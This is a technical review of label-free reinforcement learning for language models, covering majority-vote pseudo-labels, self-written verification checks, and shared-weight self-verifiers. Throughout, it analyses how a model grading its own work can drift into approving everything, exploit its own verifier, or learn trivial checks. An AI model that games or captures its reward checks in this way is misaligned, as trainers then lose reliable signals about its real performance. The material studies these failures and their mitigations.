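With independent errors, a correct solution is about 240 times as likely as a wrong one to reach the threshold. At a correlation of 0.5, it is less than four times as likely. At a correlation of 1, the ten checks give no more information than one, and a correct solution is 2.3 times as likely to reach the threshold. The drawback of independent errors is that 62% of correct solutions also miss the threshold, so checks are rewarded for rejecting them.

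Adding checks can't remove the variance caused by correlation between them. At r = 0.5, going from 10 checks to 100 multiplies the judge's work by ten but lowers the variance only from 0.116 to 0.106, and no number of checks can bring it below 0.105.

The formula also leaves out the problem in the bracket example. It measures how much the share of wrong verdicts varies around its average, which is e for any M and r. He and colleagues assume that e is below one half, but four of the five checks gave the wrong verdict on s1. If 80% of the checks the model writes continue to approve the slip, then even with fully independent errors, the variance falls from 0.032 with 5 checks to 0.0016 with 100, and the wrong solution's pass rate gets closer to 0.8.

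Majority votes also have both scatter and bias, and extra rollouts remove only the scatter. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds that more training questions may not help with the bias either. Its bound on the trained model's error includes the average gap between the pseudo-labels and the true labels, which need not shrink as the training set grows.

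A trainer can detect a shared blind spot by measuring how correlated the checks' errors are across many questions with known answers. If all ten checks err together on 30% of solutions and none errs on the rest, then e is 0.3 and r is 1, as in the bottom row of the table. But on a single question without a known answer, the trainer can't tell whether ten checks agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

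### Rewards for central and varied checks

He and colleagues worry about a second failure, in which the verifier learns to write trivial checks, such as whether the answer has the right format. They argue as if the verifier's reward were a plain pass rate, which would give the maximum to a check that passes everything. Under the rule they actually use, such a check earns 0, like check 3 in the example. But that can still be more than a demanding check earns. Suppose a demanding check rejects every incorrect solution but has a 10% chance of failing each solution counted as correct. With eight such solutions, it fails at least one of them 57% of the time, so its average reward is 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, which is less than the trivial check earns. With five, it would average +0.18.

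To keep the checks useful, He and colleagues add two rewards that depend only on the text of the checks. An embedding model turns each check into a vector, so texts with similar meanings lie close together. To calculate the reliability reward, they divide the check's distance from the centre of the group by the largest such distance and subtract the result from 1, so the farthest check gets 0. The idea is that a check near the centre is less likely to be off topic or hallucinated.

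The diversity reward encourages checks to lie in different directions from the centre. The vectors are projected onto two dimensions, so that each check has an angle θ, and a check's reward is the average of 1 − cos(θ − θ′) over all the other checks. This term is 0 for another check in the same direction, 1 for one at a right angle, and 2 for one on the opposite side. The verifier's total reward is the pass-table reward plus half the reliability reward and half the diversity reward.

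Together, the two rewards favour checks that surround the centre but are not far from it. In the bracket example, five checks evenly spaced around the centre and equally far from it would each gain 0.625 from diversity and nothing from reliability. Checks 1 and 4 would still earn the most and check 5 the least.

A verifier can also earn a high diversity reward with repetitive checks. Suppose it writes only two different checks, one of them three times and the other twice. The centre lies on the line between them, so the two groups point in opposite directions. The average diversity reward is 1.2, close to the maximum average of 1.25 for any five checks. Distance doesn't expose this repetition either. If all the checks moved proportionally closer to the centre until they were near-paraphrases of one another, their angles and relative distances would stay the same, and so would both rewards.

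Even checks with very different wording can share an error. One check might ask the judge to expand the bracket, and another to sketch the left side as a straight line and find where it equals 1. An embedding model could well place these texts far apart, but a judge that expands the bracket wrongly will also draw the wrong line. Substitution avoids this error because it doesn't require expanding the bracket. But it could also be the most unusual check in the group, and so the farthest from the centre, and the reliability reward would then count against it.

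One of He and colleagues' examples has this weakness. The question asks how many theoretical plates (separation stages) a distillation column needs to separate benzene from toluene. The model wrote one check labelled a step check and another labelled a property validation. Both rely on the McCabe–Thiele method, a graphical way of counting the plates, so a mistake in applying it could affect both verdicts. The first check also spends three of its five steps confirming that the solution uses the numbers given in the question. The second suggests comparing the result with process-simulation software, which is of little use to a judge that must reply with one word.

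Comparing the columns of the pass table would test independence more directly. Checks 1 and 4 agree on all four solutions, which suggests that check 4 adds little to check 1. But two sound checks would also agree, so without some known answers a trainer can't tell whether the checks are both accurate or share the same errors. Neither of the added rewards uses the verdicts.

The measured benefit of the two rewards is small. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 18,000 unlabelled questions with and without them, and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The model scored 63.13% without the added rewards and 64.14% with them, a difference of two questions.

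### The size of the gains

Sci-CoE training, including the stage with 30,000 unlabelled questions, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 61.62% to 65.66%, or from 122 correct answers to 130. The labelled first stage added two of the eight correct answers, and the training on pass rates added the other six.

He and colleagues report one score for each configuration, with no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. The strength of the evidence from a net gain of eight questions depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If eight went from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 20 improved and 12 got worse, the figure would be about 20%. A second training run with a different seed could also change the score, and a calculation based on one run's answers can't account for that.

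The other models give a mixed picture on the same benchmark:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained nine questions, eight of them after the labelled stage.
- Qwen3.5-4B gained seven, but only one of them after the labelled stage.
- Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the group at the start, lost four and fell from 81.31% to 79.29%.

MMLU-Pro offers firmer evidence because it has about 12,000 questions. All four models with reported scores improved on it by 1.1 to 1.6 points, with Qwen3-8B rising from 63.19% to 64.34%. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be due to the benchmark's particular choice of questions. However, they are small and include the effect of the labelled stage.

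On UGPhysics, a benchmark of undergraduate physics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 1.97 points, Qwen3-8B gained 1.34 and Qwen3.5-4B gained 0.13. Qwen3-235B-A22B graded these answers and had also been the judge during training. If training taught the policy to write in a way that this model tends to approve, part of the gains could come from that. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro don't have this problem because they are multiple-choice tests.

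He and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B had become a better verifier. It improved by 0.6 to 1.0 points on three benchmarks of judging ability. These gains are too small to suggest that training on pass rates made the model a much more critical checker.

### How much depends on the judge

In the main experiments, the policy writes the checks but doesn't apply them. When He and colleagues let the policy do the judging too, Qwen3-8B scored 59.60% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 64.14% when it was trained on the same 18,000 questions with the large judge. It answered nine fewer questions correctly than with the large judge, and four fewer than before training.

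This is again a single comparison on 198 questions, but it fits the way the checks work. If a check requires counting the plates by the McCabe–Thiele method, the judge has to solve much of the problem itself. Although it is instructed not to verify the solution independently, its verdict will depend on how well it does chemistry. Part of what the policy learns may therefore come from the knowledge of the judge, which has almost 30 times as many parameters.

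The large judge is more capable than the policy and also has separate weights, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. But the rise to 65.66% can't be credited to an 8-billion-parameter model grading itself. Without a stronger judge, the method would probably produce a smaller gain, and perhaps a loss.

### Thresholds on votes

A trainer can also apply a consensus threshold to a plain majority vote, which needs neither checks nor a judge. Any problem whose most common answer falls below a minimum share of the votes is skipped. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tried minimum shares of 0.1 and 0.2 with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the training problems of MATH. These filters were a simple alternative to the paper's own system, which trains a verifier alongside the solver.

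At first the filters raised label accuracy, as expected from removing the weakest majorities. Label accuracy then converged to that of unfiltered voting, at around 70%. Reward accuracy was no better than without a filter.

The filters gradually stopped working because their cut-off stayed fixed while the model's answers became more uniform. Training generally has this effect, even on problems the filter has so far skipped. An answer that began with 15% of the votes can rise above 20% without being rewarded directly, and the problem then enters training even though its label is no more likely to be right than before. Wrong answers that start with a large majority, such as the bracket slip with seven votes in ten, pass such filters from the first step.

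The early benefit may still have left a trace. At the end of training, the model with the 0.2 filter scored higher than the unfiltered one on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No filter | Filter at 0.1 | Filter at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.1 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| AMC | 31.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.9 | 31.1 | 31.7 |

Cleaner labels at the start could plausibly improve the rest of training. But the 0.1 filter did worse than no filter on two of the four benchmarks, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 2.9-point gain there is less than one extra problem solved on average. These results justify trying a vote filter, since it takes almost no extra computation, but they don't show that it prevents self-confirmation.

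*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter threshold. Its method, SCRL, accepts a majority answer as a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 votes, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. Otherwise no answer gets a positive label, and training only discourages answers that are both rare and reached with above-average uncertainty.

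SCRL's strict rule matters because it stops GRPO from magnifying rewards for weakly supported answers. Under plain voting, a rewarded rollout has an advantage of 3.0 when the winning answer has 10% of the votes but only 1.3 when it has 37.5%, so training pushes the model hardest towards the winning answers with the least support.

The lead requirement helps when the vote is close. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer had a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.35, the expected lead is only five percentage points. SCRL would usually give neither answer a positive label, so training would not keep reinforcing the wrong one until it dominated the vote. But on the bracket equation, where the answer containing the slip leads by seven votes to two, SCRL would give the wrong answer a positive label.

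With 32 votes per problem, SCRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B over five benchmarks from 33.1% under plain voting to 34.7%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved much more, from 41.6% to 49.3%, but most of that gain came from Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems on which the plain-voting run broke down during training. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 26.9%. These gains can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because SCRL also adds penalties and scales its rewards by vote share.

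### Weighting votes by confidence

Another way to improve a vote is to give some solutions more weight than others. SCOPE, proposed by Wang and colleagues, weights each solution's vote in proportion to the model's confidence while writing it. To measure this confidence, SCOPE averages the negative log-probabilities of the k most probable next tokens at each position. The average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others are then very improbable. SCOPE averages these values within each reasoning step and then across steps, so that a long run of easy tokens in one step can't dominate the score.

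Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with eight solutions, where three give the same wrong answer and two give the correct one. The correct answer can win the weighted vote only if the average confidence of its two solutions is more than 1.5 times that of the three wrong ones.

SCOPE also splits the 64 solutions to a problem into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label. Each label comes from a weighted vote among 32 solutions drawn at random from the whole pool. When the vote between two answers is close, different subgroups may get different labels, so both answers earn some reward and neither immediately dominates. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size during training by balancing agreement within subgroups against the variety of their labels.

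The full method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 58.21% under plain voting to 62.20%, on average over four mathematics benchmarks. Wang and colleagues then removed each component in turn, and the results suggest that confidence does little by itself:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 16.48 | 9.86 | 47.13 | 27.40 |
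| Confidence weights only | 16.67 | 11.05 | 47.91 | 26.92 |
| Subgroups only | 20.41 | 11.77 | 47.70 | 28.36 |
| Both | 22.50 | 14.90 | 52.70 | 31.00 |

Without subgroups, confidence weights changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.2 points, which is negligible on 30 problems. With subgroups, adding the weights raised accuracy by a further 2.1 to 5.0 points. The weights may matter more when each label comes from a smaller sample, or when a second plausible answer remains, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

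Better labels account for only part of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of correct pseudo-labels was 25.42% under plain voting, 29.57% under a single weighted vote over the whole group, and 30.71% under SCOPE. Wang and colleagues report the gain from plain voting to SCOPE as a relative increase of 20.81%, but about seven in ten labels were still wrong.

The model that made the mistake also supplies the confidence, and it can assign high confidence to an error it makes habitually. With two votes against seven, the correct answer to the bracket equation would win only if the model's confidence in it were more than 3.5 times its confidence in the wrong answer.

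## Keeping the verifier strict when it shares weights with the solver

A model that grades its own answers can earn more reward by writing better answers or by approving more of them. Suppose 60% of a solver's answers are correct, and the verifier approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the solver improves until 70% of its answers are correct, the reward rises to 0.72. It also rises to 0.72 if the solver stays the same and the verifier starts approving 45% of wrong answers. A verifier that approved everything would give a reward of 1, while even a perfect solver could earn only 0.9 from the original verifier.

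The average reward is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all solutions y, where π(y) is the probability that the solver writes y and r(y) is the reward the verifier gives it. A small update changes this sum by Σ r·Δπ + Σ π·Δr. The second term is zero when the verifier is separate and fixed. With shared weights, both terms can grow, and the reward curve doesn't distinguish between them.

A trainer can treat the verifier's verdicts as constants when computing the update, so that training never directly rewards leniency. The verifier can still become more lenient, because updating the solver changes weights that the verifier also uses.

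### Exploiting the verifier and rewriting it

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this side effect separately from the ordinary exploitation of a fixed verifier's mistakes. They trained a model that both produces images and scores how well they match the prompt. Some runs used the model's original weights for scoring, and others used the weights under training. All runs treated the scores as constants when computing the update.

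In both versions, the model's own score rose while three independent scoring models rated its images lower. On GenEval, which tests how well images match their prompts, the model lost 7.6 points with the frozen verifier and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal, but details drifted from the prompt; for example, a white truck became a van.

Chen and Pan checked whether the shared verifier had changed by preparing pairs of good and bad images before training and having the verifier rank the same pairs throughout. The frozen verifier's ranking score stayed at 0.812, where 0.5 is chance, while the shared verifier's fell to 0.630. They ran each setup five times, and the gap between the model's own score and the outside scores ended wider in every shared run than in any frozen run.

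Freezing the verifier therefore prevented less than half of the damage on GenEval. A frozen verifier also goes out of date as the solver changes, and here its correlation with the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then tried five rounds of 2,000 steps, updating the verifier between rounds on images it had labelled itself. Each update restored some agreement, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. Updating a frozen verifier on its own labels is thus a poor substitute for outside evidence, at least for images.

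### Checklists and repeated verdicts

Soft-SVeRL, the method of Dash and colleagues, keeps the weights shared and tries to stop the verifier from drifting. It trains a model to follow instructions, a task where a response can meet only some of the requirements. Before training starts, a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, turns each prompt into a list of yes/no questions. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions might be whether there are three bullet points, whether each is about Paris, and whether the response avoids the word.

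The model being trained then answers each yes-or-no question about its own response several times. The response passes a question if at least 75% of the answers are yes. A response that passes every question earns a reward of 1, and any other response earns the fraction of questions it passes, scaled down.

Judging one requirement at a time makes verdicts much more informative. GPT-OSS-20B, an outside verifier, approved 48% of correct responses and 34% of wrong ones when it judged whole responses. When it judged single requirements, it approved 87% of those that were met and 28% of those that were not. The J index of Rad and colleagues, which subtracts the second rate from the first, rose from 0.14 to 0.59.

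Repeated verdicts, like extra votes, reduce only the effect of chance. Suppose an incorrect item passes if at least six of eight verdicts are yes. If the verifier has a 30% chance of wrongly saying yes each time, the item passes about 1% of the time. If that chance is 80%, the item passes about 80% of the time. With only three verdicts, all of which must be yes, an item with the 80% chance passes just 51% of the time. More verdicts can therefore make an item with a persistent error more likely to pass.

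Dash and colleagues give two causes of drift. The first cause is that the solver and verifier start with the same blind spots, so the model may be overconfident when it judges the responses it finds easiest to write. A verifier that does well on a general test set can therefore still be unreliable on the solver's own responses. The second cause is that the solver and verifier share weights, so a training update to one also changes the other.

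Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own verdicts. The researchers attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves nearly every item of every response.

A comparison with a frozen verifier suggests that updating the shared weights caused most of the harm. When the original model was used as a frozen verifier for 200 steps, the score ended at 73.83%, almost where it began. The frozen verifier had the same blind spots that the shared one started with, but they only kept the solver from improving. However, the runs differ in length, and a frozen verifier did cause substantial harm in the image experiment.

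### Training the verifier to say no

Soft-SVeRL's main safeguard is to train the model on verdicts as well as responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a response, one checklist item and a label, and a verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label. Some examples come from a fixed set with known labels, so the verifier's training doesn't depend only on its own judgments. Others come from the current solver, which trains the verifier on the kind of response it now has to judge.

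The recent examples have no known labels, so the model's repeated verdicts supply pseudo-labels. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes, and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. Anything in between stays out of the verdict training. The effect of these cut-offs depends on the number of verdicts:

| Verdicts per item | Yes verdicts for a positive label | Yes verdicts for no label | Yes verdicts for a negative label |
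|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 4 or 5 | 0 to 3 |

The gap between the cut-offs keeps borderline items out of the training data. But a wrong answer that the verifier confidently accepts still enters the data as a positive example and teaches the verifier to repeat the error. Only the examples with known labels can counteract this.

Soft-SVeRL also lowers the probability of every yes verdict on a response that failed at least one checklist item. The idea follows from the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Because the formula rescales probabilities to sum to 1, a verifier that raises the reward of every response equally leaves the policy unchanged. A change in the verifier therefore helps only if it favours good responses over those the policy would write anyway. Soft-SVeRL approximates this comparison by reducing approval of the policy's own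 failures.

Penalizing yes verdicts on failed responses also discourages correct ones. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, about Paris, without the word "travel", and the response breaks only the last requirement, the verifier should say yes to the first two and no to the third. The penalty still discourages both yes verdicts because the response failed overall. A heavy penalty could therefore make the verifier too strict, which fits the finding that a smaller weight worked better.

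The rule also doesn't apply to any response that passes every item, even if it passed by mistake. If the verifier has already collapsed into approving everything, no response fails, so the penalty never applies, and the pseudo-labels are all positive too. The penalty can slow a drift towards leniency, but a trainer shouldn't rely on it to reverse a full collapse.

### How much the safeguards achieved

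With all its safeguards, Soft-SVeRL improved on the starting model by about three points. Outside verifiers did far better, although their runs were longer:

| Source of the verdicts | Steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.89 |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Shared weights, labelled examples, 3 verdicts, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77 |
| The same with penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56 |
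| Labelled and recent examples, 3 verdicts | 100 | 76.27 |
| Labelled and recent examples, 8 verdicts | 100 | 77.02 |
| Frozen copy of the original model | 200 | 73.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00 |
| Exact rules | 200 | 87.20 |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.92 |

Differences in training length make the table hard to interpret. Self-verification might have gained more after 100 steps, so comparing 77.02 with 84.20 probably overstates the advantage of the outside verifier. But the unguarded run had 400 steps in which to collapse, and a safeguarded run that hasn't collapsed by step 100 might still do so by step 400. Dash and colleagues leave longer runs to future work.

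The four safeguarded variants also differ only slightly from one to the next. On 541 prompts, one point is about five prompts, and the researchers report the best run from a sweep of learning rates for each setting. Recent examples and extra verdicts may well help, but gains of 0.7 points are too small to establish that. There is better evidence that the safeguards kept the model from getting worse for 100 steps and probably brought a modest improvement.

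Soft-SVeRL also depends on outside help. All four variants used labelled verdicts, so the results don't show whether the other safeguards would suffice without them. The checklists came from a stronger model. With GPT-OSS-20B as verifier, 200 steps of training reached 82.41% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, but only 75.07% with checklists written by the original policy.

### Making the majority answer pass a check

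CoVerRL, from Pan and colleagues, uses no labels. It takes the most frequent answer among 32 solutions as a provisional pseudo-label. The same model then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If more than half of the verdicts are positive, the pseudo-label is used for training; otherwise, the question is skipped for that step. Unlike a minimum vote share, this check can in principle reject a wrong answer that nearly every solution reached.

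The questions that survive also train the verifier. The model is rewarded for judging the majority solutions "correct". It then judges a solution with the rarest answer the same number of times and is rewarded for judging it "incorrect". Each time it judges either kind of solution to be wrong, it writes six revisions and is rewarded for those that reach the majority answer. All these rewards update the same weights.

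The method beat plain voting on each of three models. The scores below are averages over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Before training | Voting | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

Pan and colleagues emphasise the gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points measured after the model has had a chance to check and revise its first answer. Revision takes extra computation, and the voting runs never trained the model to do it. The gains on the first answer, 2.7 to 3.8 points, are a better measure of how much the training improved the solver.

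Part of the gain also depends on GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. Pan and colleagues set this limit to 28% for CoVerRL but 20% for voting, because voting collapsed at the higher limit. With CoVerRL also at 20%, the first-answer average of Qwen3-1.7B-Base drops from 36.9 to 34.4, only 1.3 points above voting. The verifier may help make the higher limit safe to use, but adding it to an existing setup and changing nothing else is likely to give a smaller improvement.

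Other ablations on Qwen3-1.7B-Base removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Majority answer needn't pass the check | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Verifier receives no training | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| No training on revisions | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Random losing answer in place of the rarest | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| Plain voting | 33.1 | 33.0 |

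Without verdict training, the result almost matches plain voting, so a small model's untrained judgement added little. Dash and colleagues' frozen verifier also helped little. The first-answer score stays 1.5 points above voting even when the majority answer doesn't have to pass the check, so training on verdicts and revisions seems to help the solver directly, apart from any improvement in the labels.

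The verifier also has to write out its reasoning to avoid another form of verifier collapse, in which it gives verdicts without checking the answers. When Pan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning, the checks shrank from over 500 tokens to bare verdicts within 100 steps, and the verdicts became much less accurate.

### What the check catches

When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with CoVerRL, label accuracy rose from 75% to about 88%, while under plain voting it stayed around 70%. Reward accuracy stayed above 90% with CoVerRL but fell from about 95% to 80% with voting.

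The verifier's rejection rates help explain the rise. It rejected about 22% of wrong answers at first and nearly 50% later, while rejecting about 5% of correct answers throughout. If 70% of the majority answers are correct and these rates apply to whole questions, the check raises label accuracy to 74% at the start, close to the reported 75%, and to 82% with the later rates. To reach 88%, the majority vote must also have improved, to roughly 79% correct. Explaining the result therefore requires both effects the researchers describe, a stricter check and a better solver.

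About half of the wrong answers still pass. Among answers with more than 20% of the votes, the verifier rejected only around 40% of the wrong ones after step 100. That figure includes many weak majorities, so it doesn't measure how well the verifier does when seven or nine out of ten solutions share the same mistake.

The effect of the check also depends on whether the verifier rejects the same wrong answers each time a question comes up. Voting among eight verdicts makes its decisions more consistent. A wrong answer that gets 80% positive verdicts passes 94% of the time, and one that gets 30% passes only 6% of the time. The check therefore probably protects some questions almost completely and leaves others almost as exposed as under plain voting. If the verifier instead rejected each wrong majority on a random half of the visits, every mistake would grow at half speed.

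Pan and colleagues also report large gains in the accuracy of the model's verdicts on benchmark problems. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 81.2% on MATH-500 and from 11.7% to 48.9% on AIME 2024. After training, the model's first answer was right on 69.0% of MATH-500, so a verifier that approved everything would score 69.0%, well below 81.2%. The verifier did worse on AIME 2024, where the solver needs it more because only 9.8% of first answers were right. A verifier that rejected everything there would score 90.2%. If the verdicts concern those first answers, an accuracy of 48.9% means that the model still approved between 46% and 57% of its wrong ones.

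### When the verifier rejects everything

Shared weights can also produce a verifier that is too strict. Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with PAG, an existing method that trains a model to check and revise its answers, and applied it to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The verifier came to reject nearly every answer, whether correct or wrong. Accuracy after revision dropped from about 45% to almost zero because the model kept replacing correct answers. First-answer accuracy then collapsed too.

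Unbalanced data can reward this collapse. Suppose 30% of the solutions reach the majority answer and the verifier judges every solution. A verifier that always says "incorrect" agrees with 70% of the labels without evaluating any of the solutions. With equal numbers of majority and rare answers, it would agree with only 50%, the same as one that always says "correct". Pan and colleagues add that the majority solutions tend to resemble one another while the wrong ones vary, so a verifier trained on unbalanced data learns much more about what wrong solutions look like.

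Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing, because the failed baseline also used PPO, while CoVerRL uses GRPO. Pan and colleagues note that balancing leaves many wrong solutions unused, which may limit the variety of mistakes the verifier learns from.

With GRPO, balanced training has the useful side effect of concentrating on the verifier's weaker skill. The strength of the update for a group of verdicts is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of verdicts that earn the reward. If the verifier approves 95% of majority solutions but rejects only half of the rare ones, the update for the rare ones is more than twice as strong.

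This correction disappears if the verifier collapses. If it outputs "correct" 99% of the time regardless of the input, 92% of groups of eight verdicts will be unanimous, and the model will learn nothing from them. Balance therefore has to be in place from the start, because it can't easily fix a verifier that already gives everything the same verdict.

The model may also earn its reward from easy verdicts instead of better solutions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) observes that verification is usually easier than solving and brings higher rewards. LongCat's developers turned on verdict training only when the solver seemed stuck, and concentrated it on hard cases. To discourage shortcuts, they also made the influence of this training depend on the quality of the solutions. They report faster convergence and better solutions.

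### Can majority labels train a verifier to overrule the majority?

CoVerRL's verifier learns only from the vote, yet it is meant to find cases where the vote is wrong. This need not be circular, because the verifier can apply what it learns from one question to another. Suppose two of ten solutions to an easy problem drop a carry, and the correct answer wins the vote. Training then rewards the verifier for rejecting a solution with a dropped carry. On a harder problem where six of ten solutions drop one, the verifier might reject the majority.

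A mistake can therefore serve as a negative example only on questions where it loses the vote. Suppose 100 questions tend to produce the bracket slip, and verdict training uses one solution containing the slip from each. If the slip loses the vote on 70 questions and wins on 30, the verifier gets 70 examples that train it to reject the slip and 30 that train it to approve it. If the numbers are reversed, the verifier learns to approve the slip.

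CoVerRL's choice of the rarest answer may weaken this effect. Suppose six solutions are correct, three contain the slip and one has a stray error. Training then uses the stray error as its negative example, although the slip is more likely to become the majority answer on other problems. Choosing a losing answer at random would sometimes select the slip, but in the ablation random choice scored slightly lower on average, by 1.0 point on the first answer and 0.3 after revision. The rarest answer is also a safer negative example, since an answer that only one solution reaches is less likely to be correct.

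The check must also avoid repeating the steps that caused the mistake. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for the angle between two lines, one of which satisfies 6x = −y = −4z. The solver set all three expressions equal to t and wrote z = t/4 instead of z = −t/4. It calculated an angle of about 114.8° and then, for no apparent reason, answered 120°. The verifier reworked the problem and made the same sign error. It rejected the solution only because 120° didn't match the calculated cosine.

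The verdict was right, since the true angle is 90°, but the verifier missed the original mistake. If the solver had answered 114.8°, the same check would probably have approved it. A different kind of check, such as substituting a point on the proposed line into 6x = −y = −4z, could have caught the sign error.

Training becomes circular when a mistaken answer gets the most votes on every problem where the mistake occurs, and the verifier makes the same mistake. In the bracket example, such a verifier earns a reward for approving x = −1. At first the rarest answer is 10/3, so the verifier learns to reject it. Once 10/3 has disappeared, the rarest answer is the correct one, x = 5, and training rewards the verifier for rejecting it.

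There is some evidence that CoVerRL's verifier learned to do more than repeat the majority vote. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 58.6 to 70.0 at judging mathematical solutions from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers, and the other two models gained about 10 points each. Because these solutions didn't come from the models' own votes, the gains show that a verifier can learn a general skill at finding errors from majority labels, but not that the skill extends to errors the solver makes habitually.

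Even when the verifier catches such an error, CoVerRL can only skip the question. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a method that can replace the majority answer. When the vote share falls within a certain range, the same model checks each of the most common answers several times, and the results determine which one becomes the pseudo-label. A correct runner-up can then earn the reward. However, the model still has to avoid repeating the majority's mistake when it checks, and a wrong answer with a high enough vote share may not trigger the check.

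### Learning only from rejections

A verifier's rejections may be trustworthy even when its approvals aren't, because it needs to find only one error to reject a solution, but an approval is justified only if the solution has no errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes NOPO, a method that discourages rejected solutions and gives approved ones no direct reward.

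When the same model solved and checked problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, its rejections were more reliable than its approvals. With Qwen3-4B, 95.8% of the rejected solutions were wrong, but so were 46% of the approved ones. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 97.4% and 44%. The verifier caught only 12.5% of the 4B model's wrong solutions and 8.8% of the 8B model's. In a typical group of 16 solutions from the 4B model, about eight would be wrong, and the verifier would reject one of them.

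NOPO's penalty on a rejected solution weakens as the solution becomes less likely than it was under the original model. With the setting used in the experiments, it weakens slowly, and a solution that has become 1,000 times less likely still receives two-thirds of the original penalty. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that the verifier didn't reject. If the verifier rejected all 16 solutions, the update is zero, because nothing in the group indicates where their probability should go.

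Not rewarding approved answers removes the direct push towards a shared mistake, but correcting the mistake still depends on whether the verifier can reject it. In the bracket example, suppose the verifier rejects the stray answer 10/3 and approves the other two. If the probability of 10/3 moves to them in proportion to their current probabilities, the slip rises from 70% to 78% and the correct answer from 20% to 22%. This is better than a majority vote, which would lower the correct answer's probability, but the slip keeps its lead. If the verifier instead rejected only the slip, the correct answer would rise to 67%.

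The benchmark results fit this account. Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO on the same verdicts, using the share of problems for which at least one of 16 solutions is correct:

| Source of rejections | Wrong solutions rejected | NOPO's gain over GRPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests for programs | 82–91% | +2.95 to +6.72 |
| Format and domain checks for logic puzzles | 35–56% | +4.99 and +5.63 |
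| The model's own verdicts on mathematics | 9–13% | +0.89 and −0.45 |

The tasks and the checks both differ, so the rejection rate may not explain the whole pattern. Still, the method brought no clear benefit with self-verification, the case that matters most here. Most of the gains came from programs that run tests or check a format, which don't share the solver's misconceptions.

Xu and colleagues deliberately made the self-verifier cautious by prompting it to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to approve when in doubt. A stricter verifier would reject more solutions, but more of its rejections would be mistaken. At CoVerRL's later rates, the verifier rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. If 70% of the answers were correct, about 19% of its rejections would be mistaken, and negative-only training would then discourage a fair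 number of correct solutions.

The measure in the table also favours variety over reliability. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt after NOPO, compared with 37.2% after GRPO and 25.0% before training. With 512 attempts, it solved 67.0% after NOPO, 48.5% after GRPO and 51.1% before training. NOPO is therefore better suited to a system that can generate and test many programs than to one that must answer once.

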